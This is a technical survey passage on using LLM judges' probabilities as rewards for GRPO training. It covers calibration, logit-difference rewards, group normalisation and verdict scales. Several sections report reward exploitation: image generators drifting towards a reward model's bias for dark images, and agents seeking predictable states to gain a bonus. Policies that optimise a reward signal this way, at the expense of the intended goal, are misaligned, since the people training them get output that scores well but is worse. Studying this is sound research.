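A judge may have noticed the other side even when the probability for it is missing. Xu asked GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence both supported and contradicted the claim. Among the "conflicting" claims on which they had chosen a side, GPT-5.6 Terra recognized the conflict in 29 of 44 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. A separate question can therefore reveal doubt that the verdict omits, though Xu measured token probabilities only for gpt-oss-120b, not for these two judges.

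Some judges can't skip the reasoning. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, allows 10 tokens for a quick verdict, and models that always reason first use all 10 before reaching a verdict.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran into the same problem in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They had a model reason about two responses before choosing A or B, and used its probabilities as training targets for a preference model. These were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the researchers clamped them to between 0.4 and 0.6. Clamping reduces the overconfidence but can't restore the lost detail, and nearly every pair ends up at 0.4 or 0.6.

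### Averaging over several critiques

Sampling several critiques and averaging their probabilities can restore some of that detail. Suppose that 70% of a judge's critiques of a response lead to a P(Yes) of 0.999, and the other 30% lead to 0.001. A single critique gives a reward near 1 or near 0, but the average over many critiques approaches 0.70. The table shows how far the average typically falls from that value (its standard deviation) and how many tokens the judge must write to score a group of eight responses. The token counts are based on 750 tokens per critique, roughly the length that *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports for a judge of images.

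| Critiques per response | Typical error | Tokens per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 6,000 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 48,000 |
| 32 | 0.08 | 192,000 |
| 180 | 0.03 | 1,080,000 |

Without reasoning, the judge would write eight tokens for the whole group. The last row shows roughly what is needed to distinguish this response from one whose true average is 0.60, if the gap must be two standard errors. Eight critiques are enough to separate a response at 0.9 from one at 0.3, but not to reliably rank two similar responses.

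When each critique leads to a probability near 0 or 1, averaging the probabilities gives almost the same answer as counting the written verdicts. In this example, six Yes verdicts out of eight give 0.75, and the averaged probabilities give 0.7495. A designer whose interface returns no probabilities therefore loses almost nothing by counting verdicts instead.

The average is graded but not necessarily calibrated. If every critique overlooks the same error, the judge can answer Yes each time and the average will stay near 1. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) treats the share of votes among several models as a raw score that still needs calibration, and the same caution applies to repeated critiques from one judge. Ji and colleagues noticed that sampling different critiques could change their judge's score probabilities. They mention averaging as an option but used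 greedy decoding instead. Greedy decoding makes the score repeatable by always choosing the same critique, but it hides the variation between critiques.

### Recalibrating the probabilities

A designer with some correctly labelled judgments can adjust a judge's probabilities after the fact. The two simplest methods work on the logit difference $d$:

$$P_{\text{temperature}} = \sigma\left(\frac{d}{T}\right) \qquad\qquad P_{\text{Platt}} = \sigma(a\,d + b)$$

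Temperature scaling fits one number, $T$, and any value above 1 pulls the probabilities towards 0.5. Platt scaling fits a slope, $a$, and a shift, $b$. The shift can correct a judge that outputs Yes too often. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that temperature scaling is Platt scaling with no shift. Neither method changes the ranking as long as $T$ and $a$ are positive.

The corrections can be large. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators and found that the best temperature ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. For a judge with two verdicts, a temperature of 2.7 turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.85, and a temperature of 9.0 turns it into 0.62. Fitting the temperature cut the expected calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing the ranking. Some judges need much less correction. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a small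 classifier whose probabilities were already fairly accurate, and a temperature of 1.75 made them almost perfectly calibrated.

A single temperature can't fix a judge that is wrong more often than right when it reports high confidence, because temperature scaling never moves a probability across 0.5. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) studied confidence that models stated in words or numbers, rather than token probabilities. On one set of science questions, temperature scaling lowered the calibration error of the small model Gemma3-1B from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030. But models of that size had an AUROC near 0.5 for detecting their own errors. Platt scaling made the stated confidence match the model's average accuracy, but didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

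Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, fits steps that never go down as the judge's score rises. In the same paper, it reduced an average of about 20 distinct confidence levels to about 5, creating ties that would carry over into a reward based on them. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared methods on combined scores from several LLM judges and found that isotonic regression overfitted and that Platt scaling was the most dependable default.

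Recalibration can change what a policy learns even though the order stays the same. Here is one group of four responses before and after temperature scaling with $T = 3$:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(Yes), original | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| GRPO advantage | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.39 | −1.72 |
| P(Yes), scaled | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| GRPO advantage | 1.15 | 0.53 | −0.15 | −1.54 |

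Training on the original probabilities makes response 3 more likely, but training on the scaled ones makes it slightly less likely. If the reward is the logit difference for a single criterion, GRPO cancels both corrections.

None of this helps much with probabilities like those of gpt-oss-120b, which were nearly identical whether or not the verdict matched the label. A calibrator could lower them all to the judge's average accuracy, but they would rank responses no better.

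### Training the score distribution

A more ambitious repair is to train the judge so that its score probabilities mean something. Jin and colleagues did this for judges of AI-generated images, which people had scored from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. Their 27-billion-parameter teacher model writes its reasoning and then gives a distribution over scores. In training, the reward for each output depends on how close its expected score $\mu$ is to the human score $\hat{s}$:

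$$r = 1 - \frac{|\mu - \hat{s}|}{5 - 1}$$

If the expected score for an image is 3.8 and people scored it 4.5, the reward is 0.825. A second reward compares the score gap between two images made from the same prompt with the gap in the human scores. Two loss terms also train the probabilities directly. One raises the probability of the human score, and the other moves the score gap towards the human gap. The researchers then trained a 9-billion-parameter student to reproduce the teacher's distribution in a single token, with no written reasoning.

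| Judge | Correlation with human scores | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 9B, fine-tuned on human scores | 0.530 | 74.6% |
| 9B, RewardDance (an earlier method) | 0.518 | 78.2% |
| 9B, trained like the teacher | 0.634 | 84.0% |
| 9B student | 0.739 | 88.6% |
| 27B teacher | 0.762 | 89.6% |

The student nearly matches the teacher with outputs about 1/750 as long. Its training may also recover some of the uncertainty that a single critique leaves out, because if the teacher's critiques lead to different distributions for similar images, the student minimizes its loss by predicting their average. Jin and colleagues don't test this directly. They use "calibration" to mean correlation with human scores, which can be high even when a judge's probabilities are much too confident. The RewardDance row shows that even correlation and preference accuracy can move in opposite directions.

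Jin and colleagues got better results when they calculated the teacher's training reward from the expected score instead of the written score, which gives the same reward to outputs whose expected scores are 3.8 and 4.2. They also used the student to train an image generator. On 400 prompts, the share of comparisons in which annotators preferred the new images was 41.3 percentage points higher than the share in which they preferred the old ones. They didn't train a second generator on written scores, so this result supports the method as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of using expected scores.

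Ji and colleagues trained a much smaller judge, with 1.5 billion parameters, to assess proposed steps in proofs for Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. The judge writes a critique and then three whole-number scores, for logic, relevance to the current goal, and clarity. The experts' labels include decimals. Alongside the usual text-prediction loss, the training penalizes the squared difference between the expected score and the label. An expected score of 3.6 for a step labelled 3.8 produces a penalty of 0.04. On 400 test records, the judge compared as follows with two others built on the same base model:

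| Judge | Squared error (logic) | Correlation | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, written score | 0.485 | 0.725 | 78.5% |
| Separate numeric output, no critique | **0.312** | 0.782 | 81.2% |
| Trained on expected scores | 0.334 | **0.824** | **84.6%** |

The judge with a separate numeric output came closest to the experts' numbers, while the one trained on expected scores ranked the proof steps most accurately. Ranking probably matters more for a reward under GRPO. The comparison with the written score changes both the training and the readout, so it can't show how much an expected score would have helped without the extra training. It still suggests that the probabilities need not collapse onto a single score after the judge writes a critique. In an example from the paper, the judge writes a 4 while its expected score is 3.842.

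## What changes when the reward is a logit difference?

The three main ways to turn a Yes/No judge's probability $p = P(\text{Yes})$ into a reward are to sample a verdict worth 1 or 0, use $p$ itself, or use the logit difference, $\log(p/(1-p))$. Using the logit difference instead of $p$ changes the goal of training. Replacing sampled verdicts with $p$ only removes noise and leaves the goal unchanged, at least until GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

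### Same average, different noise

A sampled verdict $r$ equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its mean is $p$. Because $r^2 = r$, its variance is

$$\text{Var}(r) = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The simplest group-based update subtracts the group's mean reward and doesn't divide by anything:

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} (r_i - \bar{r})\,\psi_i$$

Here $\psi_i$ is the direction in which moving the policy's parameters makes response $i$ more likely. The update is linear in the rewards, so the expected update over the verdicts the judge might draw is the same as the update with each $r_i$ replaced by $p_i$.

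If two responses have $p = 0.9$ and $p = 0.6$, one sampled verdict for each ranks them correctly 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4), reverses them 6% of the time (0.1 × 0.6) and ties them 58% of the time. The average gap between the verdicts is 0.36 − 0.06 = 0.30, which equals the gap in $p$. On average, sampled verdicts push the policy in the same direction as $p$ would, but they need more groups to do it.

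Ties become common once the responses are good. If all eight responses in a group have $p = 0.95$, the chance of eight Yes verdicts is $0.95^8$, or 66%, and the group then provides no training signal. That is the right result if the responses really are equally good. But in the other 34% of groups, usually just one response gets a No, and GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65 although it is no worse than the rest. If $p$ varies a little around 0.95, responses in the all-Yes groups also get equal rewards despite real differences between them.

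*R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) derives the expected variance within a group of $G$ 0/1 rewards that share the same $p$. It is $p(1-p)(1-1/G)$, which for eight responses is 0.22 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.04 at $p = 0.95$. *PAPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% over training. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026) found that groups of eight identical rewards made up 35% to 46% of all groups at every step it checked. These rewards recorded whether an answer was correct, so the ties show how much contrast 0/1 rewards can lose even without a judge's sampling noise.

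Dividing by the standard deviation breaks the equivalence between sampled verdicts and $p$, because the divisor depends on which verdicts are drawn. In a group of two, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. With $p$ as the reward, the response at 0.9 always gets an advantage of 1. With sampled verdicts, it gets 1 in 36% of draws, −1 in 6% and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.30. If the two probabilities were 0.961 and 0.960, the sampled average would be 0.001, while $p$ would still give 1. Sampled verdicts are noisier, but their average advantage still reflects the size of the gap, which is lost when $p$ is the reward. *AlphaBet* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, derives a similar distortion for rewards that depend on how an uncertain event turns out.

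Averaging $K$ sampled verdicts lowers the variance to $p(1-p)/K$. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) used ten verdicts per response from GPT-5 Mini, which meant 80,000 judge calls for a training run of 8,000 responses. An average of ten verdicts can take only 11 values, and its standard error is 0.158 when $p = 0.5$. Averaging works less well for the logit difference than for $p$. Ten Yes verdicts out of ten would give an infinite logit, so the designer has to smooth the counts. Adding one imaginary Yes and one imaginary No changes that infinite logit to log(11/1), or 2.40, whether the true $p$ is 0.95 or 0.9999.

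### The logit difference rewards certainty

Increasing $p$ by 0.09 adds 0.36 to the logit difference when $p$ starts at 0.50, and 2.40 when it starts at 0.90. The slope of the logit difference with respect to $p$ is $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 4 at $p = 0.5$ and about 101 at $p = 0.99$.

This matters when a policy can learn styles of answering that carry different risks. Suppose the judge always gives a cautious style 0.8, and gives a bolder style either 0.999 or 0.5 with equal probability.

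| Way of answering | Mean $p$ | Mean $\log p$ | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.8 | 0.80 | −0.22 | 1.39 |
| 0.999 or 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.35 | 3.45 |

Mean $p$ is the share of Yes verdicts the judge would give, so the cautious habit gets about 80% and the bold one 75%. A policy trained on the logit difference would still learn the bold one. The third candidate in the table, $\log p$, is also higher for the cautious habit, because it drops sharply at low probabilities and varies little between high ones.

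The same difference appears in the standard theory of training with a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy. For one prompt, the policy $\pi$ maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - b\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $b$ sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities must sum to one, which adds a multiplier $\lambda$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

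$$r(y) - b\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - b - \lambda = 0$$

and so $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}$, the solution that *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) also sets out. Putting in the two rewards gives

$$\pi^*_{p} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{p/b} \qquad\qquad \pi^*_{\text{logit}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/b}$$

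If the reference policy is equally likely to write three responses, and $b = 1$, the optimal policies write them this often:

| $p$ of the response | Trained on $p$ | Trained on $\log p$ | Trained on the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 24% | 21% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 36% | 38% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 40% | 41% | 91% |

Part of this contrast is a matter of scale. With the penalty lowered to $b = 0.04$, a policy trained on $p$ would also write the best response about 90% of the time. But changing $b$ can't remove the difference in shape. When the reward is $p$, moving from 0.50 to 0.90 raises it more than four times as much as moving from 0.90 to 0.99. When the reward is the logit difference, the first move raises it slightly less than the second. GRPO also only approximates the idealized objective these formulas describe, and it divides by each group's standard deviation, which rescales the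 reward from prompt to prompt.

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) propose aiming for a policy that writes what the reference policy would write if it were restricted to good responses. By Bayes' rule, that policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p(y)$, and the reward that produces it (at $b = 1$) is $\log p$. Their example compares two responses with $p = 0.99$ and $p = 0.999$. Training on logits multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, while training on $\log p$ multiplies it by about 1.01. They doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart.

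In their experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, a reward of this shape improved the policy more than raw scores did at the same distance from the starting model. The scores came from reward models trained on human preferences, and the researchers first compared each score with that of a reference response. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for any claim about an LLM judge's Yes and No.

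The choice of reward also matters when scores on several criteria are added together. Suppose one response scores 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another scores 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. Their summed logit differences are both 4.39, because near-certainty on one criterion offsets a probable failure on the other. Summing $p$ instead gives 1.80 for the first response and 1.44 for the second, and summing $\log p$ also ranks the first higher. Xie and colleagues avoided the problem by converting each logit difference back into a probability before combining it with the rest of the rubric.

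*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* compared these rewards in a small pilot. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, gave the probability $p$ that it had written a response itself, and this probability, in one of four forms, was the reward for a small student model. Accuracy on validation questions in mathematics and programming rose by an average of 13.3 points with $\log p$, 9.3 with the logit difference, 9.0 with $p$ and 7.3 with a verdict thresholded at 0.5. The standard errors were about 2 points and each reward had a single training run, so the logit difference and $p$ are indistinguishable. $p$ did better on mathematics and the logit difference on programming. $\log p$ did best on both tasks, but more runs are needed to confirm this.

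### The case made in RLBFF

Yes/No log-odds have been used as a reward since at least 2023. In *ZYN*, Gallego (2023) first tried the raw logit of "Yes" alone, but the policy soon collapsed because text that raised this logit also raised the logit of "No". Contrasting the two logits fixed this. Gallego offered both $p$ and the log-odds as rewards and advised choosing between them for each task. The log-odds spread the rewards over a wider range.

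The fullest argument for the logit difference comes from *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), by Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025). They trained judges to assess whether a response satisfies one stated principle, such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information". They started with a public dataset in which up to three people had written comments on each response. A language model extracted principles from the comments and labelled each one Yes, No or "partially", with a supporting quotation. The researchers dropped the partial cases and kept a principle only if every other annotator had mentioned something similar. This reduced 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000, or roughly 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning.

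With this data they trained two judges. One, based on Llama-3.3-70B, answers Yes or No in a single token. The other, based on Qwen3-32B, reasons before answering and was trained with GRPO, using the logit difference as the reward. The table compares their accuracy with that of a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses. A Bradley–Terry model learns a single quality score from pairwise preferences. RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test correctness, while PrincipleBench, which the researchers built, tests qualities such as clarity and relevance.

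| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 83.6 | 76.3 | **91.6** |
| Reasoning first | **86.2** | **81.4** | 83.8 |
| Bradley–Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |

The researchers picked a principle to suit each benchmark category, which contributed a good deal to the judge's scores. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category, the one-token judge scored 70.9 on JudgeBench, only 2 points above the Bradley–Terry model.

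They then trained Qwen3-32B as a policy, with four responses per prompt and the reasoning judge's logit difference as the reward. The policy's score on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 for a policy trained with rewards from the Bradley–Terry model. The two reward models differ in their training labels, whether they reason, and their readout. The paper's ablations vary the filtering of principles, the use of a fixed principle, the balance of Yes and No labels and the size of the base model, but none isolates the readout. No policy was trained on the same judge's $p$ or its sampled verdicts, so the gain doesn't show that the logit difference was a good choice.

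What supports that choice is a theoretical appendix, which makes three main claims.

First, different responses almost never tie, so every group produces some training signal. The same is true of $p$. Responses can still tie in the researchers' own code, which assigned a reward of −50 whenever Yes or No was missing from the 20 most probable tokens. As written, that rule also applies to a response so clearly good that No is missing from those 20. A single −50 also shrinks the differences between the other responses' advantages. In a group with logit differences of 4, 5, 6 and −50, the advantages are 0.54, 0.58, 0.62 and −1.73, so the first three responses nearly tie.

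The second claim is that, without regularization, the logit difference leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This holds for a fixed judge, since the response with the highest $p$ also has the highest logit. It can fail for a judge that reasons first, because $p$ then varies between critiques, and the response with the highest average $p$ need not have the highest average logit difference. The better of the RLBFF judges reasons first. With regularization, the optimum changes even for a fixed judge.

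According to the third claim, the logit difference puts more weight on clear successes and clear failures. Wang, Zeng and colleagues tested it in a simulation with 10,000 groups of 16 made-up probabilities. They measured the absolute size of each response's advantage relative to the group average:

| $p$ of the response | Reward is the logit difference | Reward is $p$ | Reward is a sampled verdict |
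|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 3.38 | 1.88 | 1.01 |
| 0.01–0.1 | 2.02 | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| 0.1–0.9 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.9–0.99 | 2.01 | 1.69 | 1.00 |
| Above 0.99 | 3.34 | 1.86 | 1.01 |

The simulation results match the description. The measure ignores signs, so it counts a sampled verdict at $p = 0.5$ in full, even though that verdict is equally likely to push the policy in either direction. Whether the extra weight near the extremes helps depends on how accurate the judge is there. An overconfident judge gives 0.999 to many responses that are only good, and the logit difference then gives the most weight to the distinctions that are least reliable.

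The appendix adds that the weighting adapts to the policy's progress. If the judge gives five responses 0.91, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, the rewards produce these advantages:

| $p$ | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage from $p$ | −1.41 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Advantage from the logit difference | −1.08 | −0.74 | −0.30 | 0.36 | 1.75 |

In a group of good responses, the logit difference singles out the best one and discourages most of the others. In a group of poor responses, with scores from 0.01 to 0.09, it singles out the worst one and encourages most of the others. Wang, Zeng and colleagues interpret this as exploiting success when the policy is doing well and exploring alternatives when it is doing badly. They suggest this may help, but they didn't test it in training.

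### When tiny gaps become full-sized updates

The biggest hazard, which affects $p$ and the logit difference alike, is that dividing by the group's standard deviation can make tiny differences in reward count as much as large ones. Four responses with $p$ at 0.960, 0.961, 0.962 and 0.963 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, exactly the same as responses at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Using logit differences for the first group barely changes its advantages (−1.33, −0.46, 0.44 and 1.35), because the logit difference is almost linear in $p$ over such a narrow range.

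*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) notes that when a group of up to 16 binary rewards contains both 0s and 1s, its standard deviation is at least 0.24, so dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a gap only about fourfold. Continuous rewards have no such minimum, so the same division can magnify a small gap much more.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the result an *illusory advantage*. They trained image generators on scores from reward models, which often gave nearly the same score to every image made from one prompt. As training went on, the scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark. They attribute this to the update being inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, which turns a reward model's slight bias towards dark images into a strong push towards them. A consistent bias like this is worse than random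 noise because it pushes training in the same direction in every group.

The clearest causal test comes from agents rather than judges. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained a model on simulated household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success and a small bonus for predicting what it would observe next. In a group where every attempt failed, the bonus was the main difference between attempts. If $s_i$ is the prediction score and $c$ the size of the bonus, then

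$$A_i \approx \frac{c\,s_i - c\,\bar{s}}{c\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

and $c$ cancels. Making the bonus smaller should therefore change nothing, and it didn't: with $c$ at 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, the final success rate was 1% or less. The agents had learned to stay where everything was predictable. When Wang removed only the division, success reached 51.6%, about the same as the 49.5% of an agent trained without the bonus. Most of these conditions had one training run, but a gap of 50 points is far beyond the noise.

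### Clipping, filtering and leaving out the division

The table shows what several remedies do to the highest-scoring response in each of the two groups above, with $p$ as the reward.

| Treatment of the group | 0.960 to 0.963 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| The same, but never divide by less than 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.34 |
| Drop groups with a standard deviation below 0.05 | no update | 1.34 |
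| Subtract the mean only | 0.0015 | 0.30 |
| Divide by the standard deviation of both groups together | 0.01 | 1.90 |

The second row is a clipped standard deviation, which *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests for a related training method. The small constant $\delta$ already in GRPO's formula has the same purpose, but its typical value, one in a million, is far too small to help. Clipping the advantages themselves is a weaker remedy because, as Wang, Li and colleagues note, it shrinks the update without changing its direction.

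Clipping $p$ to between 0.01 and 0.99 before taking the logit keeps the logit difference between −4.6 and 4.6, so one extreme value can't dominate a group. It doesn't change the values in the group at 0.960 to 0.963, and it ties every response above 0.99. With judges like the ones Gulati and Wunder tested, those ties discard useful information in the ordering of answers between 0.990 and 0.999.

Filtering discards the whole group, as *Uniworld-V2* (2025) does when the mean is high and the spread is low. The threshold has to suit the readout. Responses at 0.99 and 0.999 are 0.009 apart in $p$ but 2.3 apart in logits, so a filter on $p$ would drop a group that a filter on logits would keep. In the household tasks, dropping the groups in which every attempt failed raised success to 39.6%, which was still about 10 points below the agent trained without the bonus. Wang attributes the shortfall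 to the many discarded samples and to distortion that remained in the mixed groups.

Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), one of the variants compared in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), subtracts the mean without dividing. For graded rewards on open-ended tasks, the evidence mostly favours this choice. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) changed only this setting and found faster improvement and a higher peak without the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also reports better results without it when rewards were dense and noisy, but little difference on mathematics with exact 0/1 rewards.

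The division isn't always harmful. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained models to recommend items, with a reward based on the share of people who had named each one. Dividing by the group's standard deviation made one run diverge after about 850 steps. But with a control on length added, the division helped a smaller model, and the paper describes the amplification as a worst case. With the remedy in the table's last row, a standard deviation taken over the whole batch, the model kept improving. In simulated control tasks, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* found almost no difference between GRPO with and without the division, except in one setting where GRPO did worse with it.

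Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with pairwise comparisons. A second model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. If the comparisons are consistent, four images always get rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, however close they are in quality. GRPO then turns these into the same advantages each time, from −1.34 to 1.34, so win rates don't restore the size of the quality gaps. They help if comparing two similar images is more reliable than scoring each alone, but they require 28 comparisons for a group of eight.

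Leaving out the division gives more weight to prompts with larger gaps between their rewards, and this matters more for the logit difference than for $p$. A prompt whose two responses score 0.5 and 0.9 has a gap of 0.4 in $p$ and 2.2 in logits. Another, with scores of 0.99 and 0.9999, has a gap of about 0.01 in $p$ but 4.6 in logits. Training on unscaled logit differences would give about twice as much weight to the second prompt, where both responses are already excellent, unless the designer also clips $p$.

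## Does a finer verdict scale train a better policy?

A finer scale for written verdicts sometimes trains a slightly better policy, mainly when the judge is strong. The usual explanation is that a finer scale produces fewer ties, but the evidence for this is mixed. Gondara and colleagues fine-tuned 66 models and found hints of a small disadvantage for binary verdicts, but none of the models went through reinforcement learning. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the question directly by changing only the judge's format in GRPO training.

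### True/False against 0 to 10

The experiments used two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, trained on medical or scientific questions with eight responses per question. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. It checked one rubric criterion per call and wrote a critique before its verdict, which was either True/False or a whole number from 0 to 10. The True/False prompt told the judge to answer False if any part of the criterion was missing. For example, if a criterion asked for a cautious dose and the reason for it, a response with only the dose would fail under the True/False prompt but could earn partial credit on the 0–10 scale.

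A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained policies. It graded the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, and on held-out questions from their training source, RaR-Medicine. It graded the science policies on ResearchQA, which covers 75 academic fields, and on held-out questions from RaR-Science. The table shows the mean score and standard deviation over repeated runs.

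| Policy | Judge | Verdict | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | True/False | **0.140** ± 0.006 | **0.266** ± 0.004 | 0.371 ± 0.021 | 0.302 ± 0.003 |
| | | 0–10 | 0.139 ± 0.007 | 0.255 ± 0.014 | **0.400** ± 0.071 | **0.333** ± 0.019 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | True/False | 0.158 ± 0.014 | 0.280 ± 0.005 | 0.383 ± 0.005 | 0.334 ± 0.006 |
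| | | 0–10 | **0.164** ± 0.003 | **0.285** ± 0.006 | **0.402** ± 0.028 | **0.349** ± 0.005 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | True/False | **0.260** ± 0.005 | 0.313 ± 0.008 | **0.558** ± 0.006 | **0.516** ± 0.005 |
| | | 0–10 | 0.252 ± 0.008 | **0.315** ± 0.004 | 0.555 ± 0.013 | 0.505 ± 0.002 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | True/False | 0.261 ± 0.004 | 0.321 ± 0.004 | 0.557 ± 0.007 | **0.522** ± 0.007 |
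| | | 0–10 | **0.269** ± 0.003 | **0.326** ± 0.005 | **0.589** ± 0.014 | 0.520 ± 0.011 |

The 0–10 scale had the higher mean in 10 of 16 comparisons. If each comparison were a coin flip, it would do at least that well 23% of the time. It had the higher mean in seven of the eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, with an average advantage of 0.011 across all eight, but in only three of the eight with Qwen2.5-3B.

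These gaps are about as large as the variation between runs. The median gap is 0.008, and the median standard deviation is 0.006. The gap exceeds the sum of the two standard deviations in only five comparisons, four of which favor the 0–10 scale. The comparisons aren't independent, because each trained policy was evaluated on two tests. GPT-OSS-20B is also from the same model family as the grader, which may have helped the policies it trained, though this applies to both formats.

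A check with a larger policy and judge, both Qwen2.5-7B, gave a similar result. Policies trained with the 0–10 scale scored higher in three of four comparisons, by 0.004 to 0.024, and lower in the fourth, by 0.010. Each score is the best from any point in training and has no measure of spread.

### Do fewer ties explain the gain?

Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to finer distinctions between responses. They found that the 0–10 scale lowered the average share of response pairs within a group that received equal rewards in all eight training settings. In seven of the settings, it also lowered the share of groups in which all eight rewards were equal.

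The measures can differ widely. In the earlier example of six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0, over half the pairs tie, yet the group isn't uniform. Breaking those ties would hardly change the update. If the finer scale separated two of the 0.8s by 0.02, their advantages would differ by about 0.08, while each would still differ by about 3.0 from the advantage of the response that scored 0.

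Uniform groups, in which every response gets the same reward, waste more of the judge's work than tied pairs do, but they were already rare. With True/False verdicts, 26% to 38% of pairs tied during the first 80 training steps, but only 3% to 8% of groups were uniform. The finer scale could therefore prevent at most about one group in twelve from being uniform.

Other results from the same study are evidence against ties being the main cause. When GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3-1.7B's medical responses with a True/False verdict and no critique, 69.4% of pairs tied and 38.8% of groups were uniform. When it wrote a critique first, 34.8% of pairs tied and 6.2% of groups were uniform. The resulting policies scored almost the same, at 0.262 and 0.261 on HealthBench and 0.323 and 0.321 on RaR-Medicine. The tie figures come from one run per setting and the scores are averages over several runs, but if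 ties mattered greatly, a sixfold rise in uniform groups should have visibly lowered the scores.

Judging all the criteria in one call gave a more mixed result. With Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, it raised the share of uniform groups from 4.7% to 25.3% for one policy and from 2.6% to 33.8% for the other. Scores fell in three of the four comparisons, but judging the criteria together also tended to make verdicts less accurate, so the ties may not have caused the lower scores.

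### A better reward from a less accurate judge

The finer scale did not make judgments more accurate overall. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing each judge with three stronger models on responses collected from training, using the stronger models' majority verdict for True/False and their average score for 0–10. The 0–10 format was less accurate in all four settings with GPT-OSS-20B, the judge whose 0–10 rewards worked best, but more accurate in three of the four with Qwen2.5-3B. In seven of the eight settings, the judge's critique supported its verdict less often on the 0–10 scale.

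The 0–10 scores were steadier in seven of eight settings, agreeing more across repeated calls and changing less when the prompt asked the judge to be stricter or more lenient. However, the measures weight changes in the two formats differently. A one-point difference on the 0–10 scale lowers agreement by 0.1, while a change from True to False lowers it by 1.

A less accurate judge can still give a better reward, because GRPO cancels errors shared by every response in a group. Accuracy on the few criteria that separate those responses matters more than overall accuracy.

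### Verdict first, critique second

In a second experiment, the judge always gave True/False verdicts but wrote its critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all, depending on the condition. Writing the critique after the verdict gave the best score, or tied for it, in 12 of 16 comparisons.

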